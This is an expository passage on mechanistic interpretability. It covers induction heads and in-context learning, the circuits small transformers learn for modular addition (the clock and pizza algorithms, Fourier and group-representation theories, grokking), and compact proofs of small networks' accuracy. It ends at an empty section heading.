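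Different circuits can produce the same behaviour. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the Anthropic researchers saw signs of a second method: an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and retrieves its position, then the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends there. Finding induction heads in many models is therefore good evidence that the behaviour is universal, but weaker evidence that they all use the same circuit.

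### A sudden change early in training

A transformer predicts the end of a long text better than its beginning, because it can use what came before. This is one meaning of in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its input without changing its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning, even in large models. They suggested that these heads also complete patterns loosely, so that if B followed A earlier in the text, a token similar to A leads the head to predict something similar to B.

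"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers at many points in training. The small ones had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the "full-scale" series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Nobody could read circuits from the weights of models with MLPs, so the paper defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and raise that token's logit. The paper measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens.

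In every model with more than one layer, this measure jumped early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. It rose from less than 0.15 nats, the unit of loss, to about 0.4 and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a bump there, the only part of training where the curve was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

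The team called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. The models' predictions of individual words changed in ways that fit the circuit. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

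Changes that coincide could still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new key at *j* = *s* × key at *j* + (1 − *s*) × key at *j* − 1,

where training sets *s* between 0 and 1. This does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should now be enough for an induction head. One-layer models with the change did go through the jump in in-context learning, and two-layer models went through it earlier than before. The experiment is convincing because the prediction depends on the details of the circuit.

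The strongest evidence came from ablations, in which the team removed attention heads from the small models one at a time, more than 50,000 times in all. In attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Attention heads are the only part of such a model that moves information between positions, so together they must account for all of its in-context learning. In small models with MLPs, the ablations still showed that induction heads contribute, but heads and MLPs can interact, so the effect of removing a head no longer equals its contribution.

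Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on the full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each, so the link between induction heads and in-context learning in these models rests mainly on timing. They call this evidence correlational and suggest that the models may learn at that point in training to combine heads across layers in general, with induction heads only the easiest result to detect. They did find heads in the 13-billion-parameter model that copy random sequences and also do something more abstract. One of them attends to the matching word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of the models' in-context learning they explain.

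*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models of about a billion parameters and compared the formation of induction with that of the attention sink, the tendency of many heads to attend to the first token by default. In the models trained on a newer web corpus, one formed after 10 to 20 times as many training tokens as the other. This rules out a single large reorganisation of attention, but it doesn't rule out the rival explanation, because an attention sink doesn't need heads to work together.

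Olsson and colleagues point out that, after the phase change, a two-layer model and a model with 13 billion parameters score about the same on this measure. The large model predicts better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. The measure therefore doesn't capture much of what people value in large models' use of context.

### Function vectors

Many researchers instead use "in-context learning" to mean that a model can complete a new example after seeing a few worked ones, such as countries and their capitals. Olsson and colleagues mention this few-shot meaning but chose the other because it is more general.

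*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose combined output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, a researcher averages a head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task, and replace the head's output with the average. If the correct capital becomes more probable, the head carries information about the task. Some of these heads were also induction heads, but others did not respond to repeated random tokens.

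Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. The top 2 per cent of heads by each score didn't overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent in the rest. The two scores were still correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

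Earlier ablation studies overstated the importance of induction heads for few-shot learning because some of these heads are also strong function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell. When they spared those that were also strong function-vector heads, accuracy in models above a billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing induction heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

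On Olsson's own measure, by contrast, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as models grew. Induction heads therefore help models use long texts, as Olsson and colleagues thought, but the broad claim fails for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also count the change with scale as evidence against strong versions of universality, and in this case a small model would have been a poor guide to a large one.

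Induction heads may still matter to few-shot learning as a stage in its development. In the Pythia models, whose developers published many training snapshots, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had scored highly as induction heads earlier in training, but Yin and Steinhardt never saw a function-vector head become an induction head. They suspect that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. Ablating heads in the finished model can't settle this because, as Barez and colleagues stress, ablation shows whether a head is necessary at that checkpoint, not whether its formation caused an ability to develop.

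*What Survives the Reset* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It compared models that started from the trained layers of a "donor" model with models that started from random weights. With a donor trained on English, the advantage in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, peaked at about 30 per cent, while only the model with donor layers had induction heads. Most of that advantage disappeared between about 15 and 30 million words of training, as the comparison model formed its own induction heads. The remaining gap then shrank slowly to about 4 per cent. But a donor trained on artificial bracket sequences also gave a head start, of about 15 per cent, before any model had induction heads.

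How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how engineers build it. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) examined models that gain layers during training by copying existing ones, and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both relied more on induction heads than ordinary transformers did. In the 3-billion-parameter models that gained layers, most of the strongest induction heads at the end of training came from copies of early ones.

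### Why would training build half a circuit?

How the circuit forms is puzzling, because training favours only changes that lower the loss, and each head seems useless without the other. A previous-token head helps very little until a later head uses the information it adds, and an induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head exists.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues studied induction heads with artificial text in *Birth of a Transformer* (2023). Most characters were chosen according to how often they follow the previous character in Shakespeare. A few trigger characters were each given a random successor, which stayed the same throughout a sequence but was chosen again for the next one. A model can learn the Shakespeare frequencies during training, but to predict a trigger's successor it has to look back at what followed that trigger earlier in the sequence. When the same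 triggers were used in every sequence, a two-layer transformer predicted their successors after the first occurrence with over 99 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for a one-layer transformer.

For the mathematics, Bietti and colleagues simplified the transformer to one head per layer and left many of its matrices at their random starting values. They treat each remaining matrix as an associative memory:

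W = sum of *α* × (output vector) × (input vector)ᵀ.

Random vectors with many entries are almost at right angles to each other, so multiplying W by one stored input returns mainly the output paired with it. The induction circuit needs three memories: one that links each position to the previous one, one that matches a trigger with its copy, and one that turns the attended token into a prediction.

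In an idealised setting, three gradient steps can provably build an induction head's memories in reverse order, from the output back to the first layer. At the start, the second layer's head attends almost equally to everything. That mixture always includes the right next token, so learning to copy from it helps a little. Once copying works, attending to the right place helps more, so the second layer's matching improves next. The first layer then learns to attend to the previous token.

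The proof assumes unlimited data and trains one matrix at a time. In experiments with finite data, the team froze some matrices for the first 300 steps and found that the attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had learned to copy. They write that language modelling probably needs more elaborate models.

*The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) used still simpler data. Each training sequence comes from its own Markov chain, usually with two or three states, where the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. If the current state has occurred *N* times before, and state *j* came next *c* times, the best estimate of the probability that *j* comes next is (*c* + 1) ÷ (*N* + *k*), where *k* is the number of states. With two states, if *j* came next in three of four earlier cases, the estimate is 4 ÷ 6, or 67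 per cent. Trained two-layer transformers came close to this rule. Their induction heads attended to every token that had come after the current state, instead of copying just one.

The models learned the correct rule in stages. They first treated all states as equally likely, then predicted whichever states were common in the sequence, and then switched rapidly to the correct rule. The second stage seems to delay the third, since training went faster on chains where counting single states didn't help. Edelman and colleagues also analysed a simplified linear version, in which the first layer gets a useful learning signal only as the second layer approaches its correct weights. This agrees with the order that Bietti and colleagues found.

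Their analysis also made a stranger prediction, that before reaching the solution, the first layer would attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, even though only looking back by one is useful. The team then saw this in real transformers trained on the same task. Few theories of circuits have made such a specific and unexpected prediction.

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) focuses on why induction heads form suddenly. In Reddy's task, a small attention-only network sees a sequence of labelled items, then one of those items again, and must give its label. It can copy the label from the sequence or memorise it in its weights. Which one it learns depends on the data, for instance on whether items come in clusters. It learns to copy abruptly, when an induction head forms. Reddy reproduced this abrupt change in a model with only a few parameters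 and traced it to nested steps, each of which the model can learn only after the one before.

Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, generalised the problem to sequences in which a hidden graph specifies the earlier position each token depends on. They proved that training a simplified two-layer transformer stores this graph in the first attention layer, because the gradient is largest between positions that carry the most information about each other. When each token depends on the one before it, the transformer learns an induction head.

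All four groups tested their theories on small networks and artificial data. Researchers still use this approach. For example, *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) offers a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge.

### Predicting the date in real language models

Evidence from natural text supports these theories on one point. If the phase change comes from how the layers depend on each other, it shouldn't need a burst of special data. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training samples contributed most to induction heads and found them spread evenly over training. Moving influential samples from other periods into the critical window strengthened the heads just as well, and the heads still developed when the researchers masked 95 per cent of the samples in that window.

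The timing is harder to predict. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on web text while varying the batch size *B*, which is the number of text chunks per update, and the context size *C*, which is the length of each chunk in tokens. They also used the Pythia models. Induction heads began to form after about

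N = 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens.

For chunks of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens with a batch of 16 and about 410 million with a batch of 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Model size made no significant difference from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, but the formula is a regression, so the correlation mostly shows how well it fits the data.

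The team also varied how often tokens recur and how reliably the same token follows them, using artificial text with natural word-pair statistics. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When 10 per cent of tokens completed a repeat of the form A, B, …, A, induction heads formed if B came next at least 30 per cent of the time, but not at 10 or 20 per cent. When B came next only 10 per cent of the time, induction heads did not form however often tokens recurred.

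Artificial tasks can be misleading about when induction heads form. Aoyama and colleagues note that Zucchet and colleagues found that longer contexts delay the heads in a recall task. In that task, a longer context mainly makes the right token harder to find. In natural text, Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads appeared after fewer updates when contexts were longer, which they attribute to the larger number of tokens in each update. Changing only the amount of repetition affected how quickly the heads strengthened, but did not significantly change when they appeared.

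The formula also seems to be wrong for the models in which the phase change first became known. Olsson's small models trained on about a million tokens per update, in chunks of 8,192 tokens. With these settings, the formula puts the change at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but Olsson and colleagues saw it at 1 to 3 billion. However, their chunks were longer than any in Aoyama's own training runs, and the two teams mark the start of the change differently. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens, and the formula has no term for it. None of the four theories yields the exponents 0.63 and 0.38, so nobody can yet calculate how a different learning rate should change the prediction.

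## Modular addition in small transformers

Theory has gone further on addition modulo 113, a much simpler problem than predicting text. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Researchers have read an algorithm for this task from the weights of small transformers, and others have since derived its main features from the mathematics of training.

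The task first attracted attention because networks learn it in an odd way. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported that a network trained on a small artificial dataset can go from chance to perfect accuracy on new examples long after it has overfitted the training examples, which they called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons, trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The transformer soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for around 10,000 passes through the training data (epochs), then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

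### Adding by rotating

The trained network places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating. At frequency *k*, the number *a* gets an angle *A* of *k* × *a* ÷ 113 full turns, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. The network then combines the two inputs with the identities

cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*

sin(*A* + *B*) = sin *A* cos *B* + cos *A* sin *B*

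and gives each possible answer *c*, with angle *C*, the score

cos(*A* + *B* − *C*) = cos(*A* + *B*) cos *C* + sin(*A* + *B*) sin *C*.

Adding three hours to ten o'clock shows how this works. Each hour on a clock face is 30 degrees, so ten o'clock is at 300 degrees, with cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, and three hours is 90 degrees, with cosine 0 and sine 1. The identities give cos(*A* + *B*) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866 and sin(*A* + *B*) = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The score for 1 is 0.866² + 0.5² = 1, the score for 2 is 0.866, and the score for 7, on the opposite side, is −1. The network needs no separate step for totals above 12, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

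One circle would leave the right answer barely ahead. The main network that Nanda and colleagues analysed uses five frequencies and adds up their scores. With equal weight on each, the scores for the right answer and for two wrong ones are:

| Frequency | Right answer | Off by 8 | Off by 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
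| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

With frequency 14 alone, an answer that is off by 8 scores almost as well as the right one. Frequency 35 rules out that wrong answer, and frequency 52 does most to rule out the answer that is off by 16.

The identities require multiplying one input's wave by the other's. A weighted sum can't do this, but an attention head can, because it multiplies what it copies by an attention weight, and here both the copied values and the weight vary as waves of the inputs. Two of the four heads work this way at one frequency each, and the other two mainly strengthen the embeddings. The neurons also help form the products.

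### How well the formula fits

The first clue was that every part of the network responded periodically to its inputs. A Fourier transform splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, and for 113 numbers there are 56 distinct frequencies. Only six were present in significant amounts in the embeddings, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

If the account is right, the weights that turn neuron activations into scores should contain only the sines and cosines of the five frequencies, ten patterns in all. They did, to within 0.55 per cent. Along the ten matching directions, multiples of cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*) explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the neurons' activations. A formula with five adjustable coefficients explained 95 per cent of the variance in the about 1.4 million scores the network produces across all inputs. A simple expression in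 the waves of one frequency approximated 433 of the 512 neurons well, and replacing those neurons with their expressions raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues also ablated frequencies in the scores. Removing any one of the five raised the loss considerably, while removing any other did not raise it. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent, so the circuit alone performs better than the whole network. When they instead removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

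Few circuits have passed so many different tests. The same analysis also worked on networks with different random starting weights, prime numbers, numbers of layers and amounts of training data. Among the networks the researchers trained with weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, every one that generalised used some version of the algorithm.

### Gradual change under a sudden jump

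Once they knew the circuit, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier snapshots of the network, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is calculated with only the five key frequencies kept in the scores, so it shows how well the rotation circuit would do by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Removing them should hardly affect a network that has memorised its answers, since those answers are spread over many frequencies, but a network that relies on rotation should do badly.

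The network memorised the training data until about epoch 1,400. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, its training and test losses barely moved, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was already forming. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss dropped only then. The sudden jump in accuracy therefore came after the network had learned the general method, when memorisation stopped interfering with it.

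Weight decay matters because memorising takes more weight with every additional pair, whereas the rotation circuit takes the same amount for any number of pairs. The experiments fit this explanation. Without weight decay or another form of regularisation, the networks never grokked. Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the pairs generalised at once, and those trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Barez and colleagues report that Varma and colleagues used the competition between the two solutions to make new predictions, which experiments confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising if training continues on too little data.

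The progress measures are less useful for prediction. Nanda and colleagues had to know the final frequencies to compute either one, and they say they can't predict when the jump will come. All five of their main runs finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

### Clocks and pizzas

The account covers only some of the networks that solve the task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar transformers on addition modulo 59. They call the rotation method the Clock algorithm. When they fixed the attention weights at a constant value, the network still arranged the numbers in circles but combined them by a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm.

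In the Pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. On the clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way out from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or one o'clock. The midpoint between 6 and 7, which also add up to 1, is at 195 degrees and almost at the rim, and doubling 195 gives 390, which is 30 again. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer owns a pair of opposite slices. The resulting score is

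|cos((*A* − *B*) ÷ 2)| × cos(*A* + *B* − *C*).

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, so the right answer scores 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 6 + 7. For 10 + 4 the score is zero, because 10 and 4 are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) stresses that averaging is linear. The Clock algorithm, by contrast, has to multiply. After averaging, the Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce.

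Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the score for the right answer depended on the difference between the inputs in the network with constant attention, but not in the one with ordinary attention. After they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. This network got 33 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on another.

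They then blended constant and trained attention in different proportions. The networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock as the share of trained attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. The switch can't be detected from the task or the test accuracy, because both kinds of network add new pairs perfectly.

A result in the appendix is harder to reconcile with universality. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy had circular embeddings, and with two to four layers the share was between 6 and 12 per cent. The other embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. However, a network fails the circularity test if the main directions of its embedding mix two frequencies, so some of the networks that failed may still use waves. Zhong and colleagues left the question for later study.

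### Other groups, and what recurs

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone. The rotations and reflections of a polygon form another group, as do the ways of reordering five cards. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used groups in *A Toy Model of Universality* to test whether different networks learn the same circuits. Their proposal relies on representations, which assign a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. Irreducible representations can't be broken into smaller ones. For modular addition, they amount to rotations at a single frequency.

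In this account, the network turns its inputs *a* and *b* into matrices *R*(*a*) and *R*(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of *R*(*a*)*R*(*b*)*R*(*c*⁻¹). The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer. For a two-by-two rotation matrix, the trace is twice the cosine of the rotation angle, so the clock formula is a special case. The trace formula explained 95 to 98 per cent of the variance in the scores for addition modulo 113, but only 46 to 68 per cent in three runs on the rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon.

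Stander and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, disagreed and explained such networks through cosets, which are shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one. On the clock, 12, 3, 6 and 9 form a smaller group, and 1, 4, 7 and 10 are one of its cosets. Knowing one coset that contains the answer narrows down the possibilities, and knowing several overlapping ones can identify it.

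The two descriptions can be hard to tell apart because a single neuron may fit both. On the clock, a wave of frequency 4 has the same value at 12, 3, 6 and 9, so a neuron tuned to that frequency also detects a coset. Finding representations in the weights therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) tries to unify the algorithms for modular addition. It argues that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 12 leaves 1 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 4, it must be 7. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, the sets of numbers that share a remainder when divided by a factor of the modulus. But a wave of frequency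 15 repeats about every 3.93 steps, so if a neuron following that wave responds strongly to one number, it also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below. Several groups of neurons with different periods together single out one answer. After the researchers renumbered the inputs, neurons from a pizza network looked almost identical to the simplest kind of neuron.

This places what the networks share at a more abstract level, where universality is easier to defend but tells a researcher less about what a particular network will do. The difference that Zhong and colleagues measured remains, since the scores still follow different formulas.

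The choice of frequencies varies most. In each of four runs on addition modulo 113, Chughtai and colleagues found three or four key frequencies, and only one frequency appeared in more than one run. How networks combine the waves depends on the architecture, but the waves themselves recur widely. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, computes cos(*A* + *B*) and sin(*A* + *B*) to within 1 per cent. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the products from the trigonometric identities inside an image generator that had learned to draw the answer to a sum. Modular addition is therefore good evidence that features are universal, but much weaker evidence that circuits are.

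### Why training finds waves

A network can do modular addition without using waves. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) describes one that looks up every sum. It has two neurons for each pair of inputs. Because ((*x* + *y*)² − (*x* − *y*)²) ÷ 4 = *xy*, the two neurons together respond only when both inputs are present. For addition modulo 113, the network would need 25,538 neurons. It would answer perfectly and have no interesting Fourier structure.

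Morwani and colleagues use the margin to explain why training avoids this solution. For each input, they take the gap between the score for the right answer and the highest score for a wrong one, and the margin is the smallest of these gaps. Larger weights widen every gap, so a fair comparison requires networks whose weights have the same overall size. An earlier theorem shows that, as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest penalised loss approach the largest possible margin.

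The researchers worked out which networks have the largest margin. They assumed one hidden layer, at least 4(*p* − 1) neurons for addition modulo *p*, a particular measure of weight size, and neurons that square their input instead of applying ReLU. Squaring a sum of cosines multiplies them together, because (cos *A* + cos *B*)² contains the term 2 cos *A* cos *B*. In every network with the largest margin, each neuron's weights follow a single frequency, its output phase is the sum of its two input phases, and every possible frequency appears in at least one neuron.

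Nanda's work had already shown that trained networks use Fourier features, so deriving them explained a known result. The size of the margin and the use of every frequency were new, testable claims. Networks trained on addition modulo 71 approached the predicted margin, and all 35 frequencies appeared. With ReLU neurons and a more common penalty, each neuron typically had about 90 per cent of its strength at one frequency. But the theorem doesn't fit the original transformer, which used five frequencies out of 56. It also describes the best possible network and doesn't explain how training reaches it.

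### Predicting the order of learning

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) derives how training proceeds in two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first every neuron is dormant, with almost no effect on the output. Each dormant neuron slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error. When one has grown large enough, it becomes active, the loss drops sharply, and the active neurons settle into the best arrangement they can reach. The process then repeats with the remaining dormant neurons and the error that is left, so the loss falls in steps.

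For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent each number by shifting the entries of one fixed list, the template. They proved that a dormant neuron that best matches the error has the single-frequency form, at whichever frequency is strongest in the template. Once the network has learned that frequency, the same calculation applies with it removed, so the network learns frequencies from the strongest to the weakest. The theory also predicts how high each step of the staircase is:

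loss after *k* frequencies = sum of (strength)² ÷ *p* over the frequencies still to come.

They tested this on addition modulo 20, with 18 neurons and a template made of three waves of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula predicts a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, then 0.31 and finally zero. The network learned the three waves in the predicted order, and a numerical simulation of the theory followed the real training closely. They derived the order, the loss levels and a lower bound on the waiting times from the template. This is much closer to what Simon and colleagues mean by a theory than a description of a finished circuit is.

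The usual encoding represents each number as a single 1 among zeros. This makes all frequencies equally strong, so the theory doesn't predict which ones a network will learn. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the selection to a "lottery ticket mechanism", in which each neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it learns. This would explain why different runs learn different frequencies.

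Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the staircase theory to any finite group and to sequences of *k* elements. Networks learn one irreducible representation at a time, and the order depends on its strength in the encoding and on its dimension *n*, the size of its matrices. With the usual encoding and real-valued representations, the priority of a representation is proportional to

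1 ÷ *n*^((*k* − 1)/2).

A one-dimensional representation therefore has twice the priority of a four-dimensional one when the network combines two elements, and 16 times the priority when it combines five. Chughtai and colleagues had suspected that networks learn low-dimensional representations first, but the pattern was hard to detect, and inspecting circuits left the question open. Marchetti and colleagues settled it with a theory that explains the difficulty: the earlier experiments combined only two elements, where the effect is small. They found a pronounced effect on longer sequences.

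They also calculated how many neurons a two-layer network needs to learn the task exactly. For addition modulo 20, their formula gives 60 neurons to add two numbers and 960 to add five. Results from 2,205 training runs with different group sizes, widths and sequence lengths were consistent with this scaling. For deeper networks, they constructed solutions that need far fewer neurons but did not prove that training finds them.

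*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise has a theorem for arbitrary finite groups in which each neuron keeps a single representation and its mirror image. These proofs are about how features arise, unlike proofs that a particular small network computes what someone claims it computes.

The assumptions still leave out much of what Nanda and colleagues studied. Both staircase analyses assume two-layer networks with polynomial neurons, squared error and tiny starting weights. They also assume that several neurons become active together, and Marchetti and colleagues assume, based on experiments, that these neurons then keep the same representation. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a sufficiently wide ReLU network with suitable waves as weights can add correctly, but training might not find those weights. Most importantly,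 Morwani, Kunin, Marchetti and their colleagues all analyse training on every possible input. With no unseen pairs, there is no gap between memorising and generalising, so their derivations explain the waves but not grokking.

### A task with known mathematics

Mathematicians had worked out the right description of modular addition long before anyone trained a network on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that all the sums share a simple structure in Fourier terms, although they look like a large table of separate facts. When Nanda and colleagues saw periodic activations, they knew which transform to apply and which identities to look for. They could also check their formula on all 12,769 inputs.

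The theorists also relied on knowing the target function exactly and on its being simple in Fourier terms. They needed both to get a neat formula for the average over all inputs, which they used to calculate which direction a dormant neuron will turn. For other groups, representation theory takes the place of Fourier analysis. Nobody has a comparable formula for whether a picture shows a dog or which word comes next in a novel.

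Researchers understood the task completely but still couldn't tell from it which algorithm a network would use. The first careful study found only the clock algorithm, and the pizza algorithm appeared when other researchers changed the attention. Zhong and colleagues' non-circular networks answer the same sums perfectly, but their paper doesn't explain how.

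## Proofs and exact accounts of very small networks

Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition explained 95 per cent of the variance in their network's scores. The other 5 per cent could be harmless noise, or it could decide the answer for some inputs. Several groups have proposed a stricter standard, that researchers fully understand a network only when they can use their explanation to calculate how well the network performs. So far, researchers have met this standard only for very small trained networks.

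### Proving that a network finds the largest number

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures understanding of a network by the proofs it makes possible. Each proof gives a lower bound on the network's accuracy, for instance that it answers at least 95 per cent of inputs correctly. A good proof is short, and its bound is close to the true accuracy. It takes no understanding to prove that accuracy is at least zero, or to get the exact figure by running every possible input. A short proof with a close bound should require knowing how the network works.

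Most of each proof is a computation. A program takes the weights and returns a number, and a mathematical argument shows that this number cannot exceed the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues estimate the length of the proof from the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.44. For the input 29, 29, 29, 30, the 30 therefore gets 3.44 ÷ (3.44 + 3), or 53 per cent of the attention, which is more than the three 29s get combined.

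The brute-force proof runs the network on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. A shorter proof uses the fact that the head outputs a weighted mixture of what it copies. If the network is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them, so the number of cases grows only with the cube of the vocabulary size. The shortest proofs also group all sufficiently small numbers together, which works because attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number attended to.

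| Proof | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces the operations by only another factor of 16 and loses 25 points.

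Short proofs lose accuracy because they have to use worst-case values for whatever they skip. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablation, except that the proof sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values instead of their averages. Suppose two parts of a network contribute 5 and −4 to the right answer's lead when the last number is 10, and 1 and 0 when it is 20. The real lead is 1 in both cases. A proof that takes the worst value of each part separately gets 1 − 4 = −3, so it can't show that the right answer wins in either case. The averaging trick in the table moves each number's average contribution from the second part to the first before taking the worst values, which gives the correct lead of 1.

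Errors with no known pattern, which Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, are harder to handle. The matrix that sets the attention scores has one dominant pattern, which corresponds to the size of the number and is about 620 times stronger than the next. Keeping only that pattern causes little error. But this matrix is the product of several others, and the proof would be shorter if it simplified each of those separately. Each simplification adds only a small error, but nobody has described how these errors combine, so the proof has to allow for them all reinforcing each other. The resulting error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes it useless. In a simpler case, a hundred errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100.

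Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists for why such errors don't build up across layers. If so, compact proofs could be impossible for deep networks even when the account of the circuit is right. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

Gross and colleagues' 102 proof strategies support the link between proofs and understanding. Shorter proofs tended to leave fewer aspects of the network unexplained. Among proofs that kept only the dominant attention pattern, bounds were tighter for networks that fitted this simplification better. But the team had worked out the algorithm beforehand, and they say the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

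### A test between rival explanations

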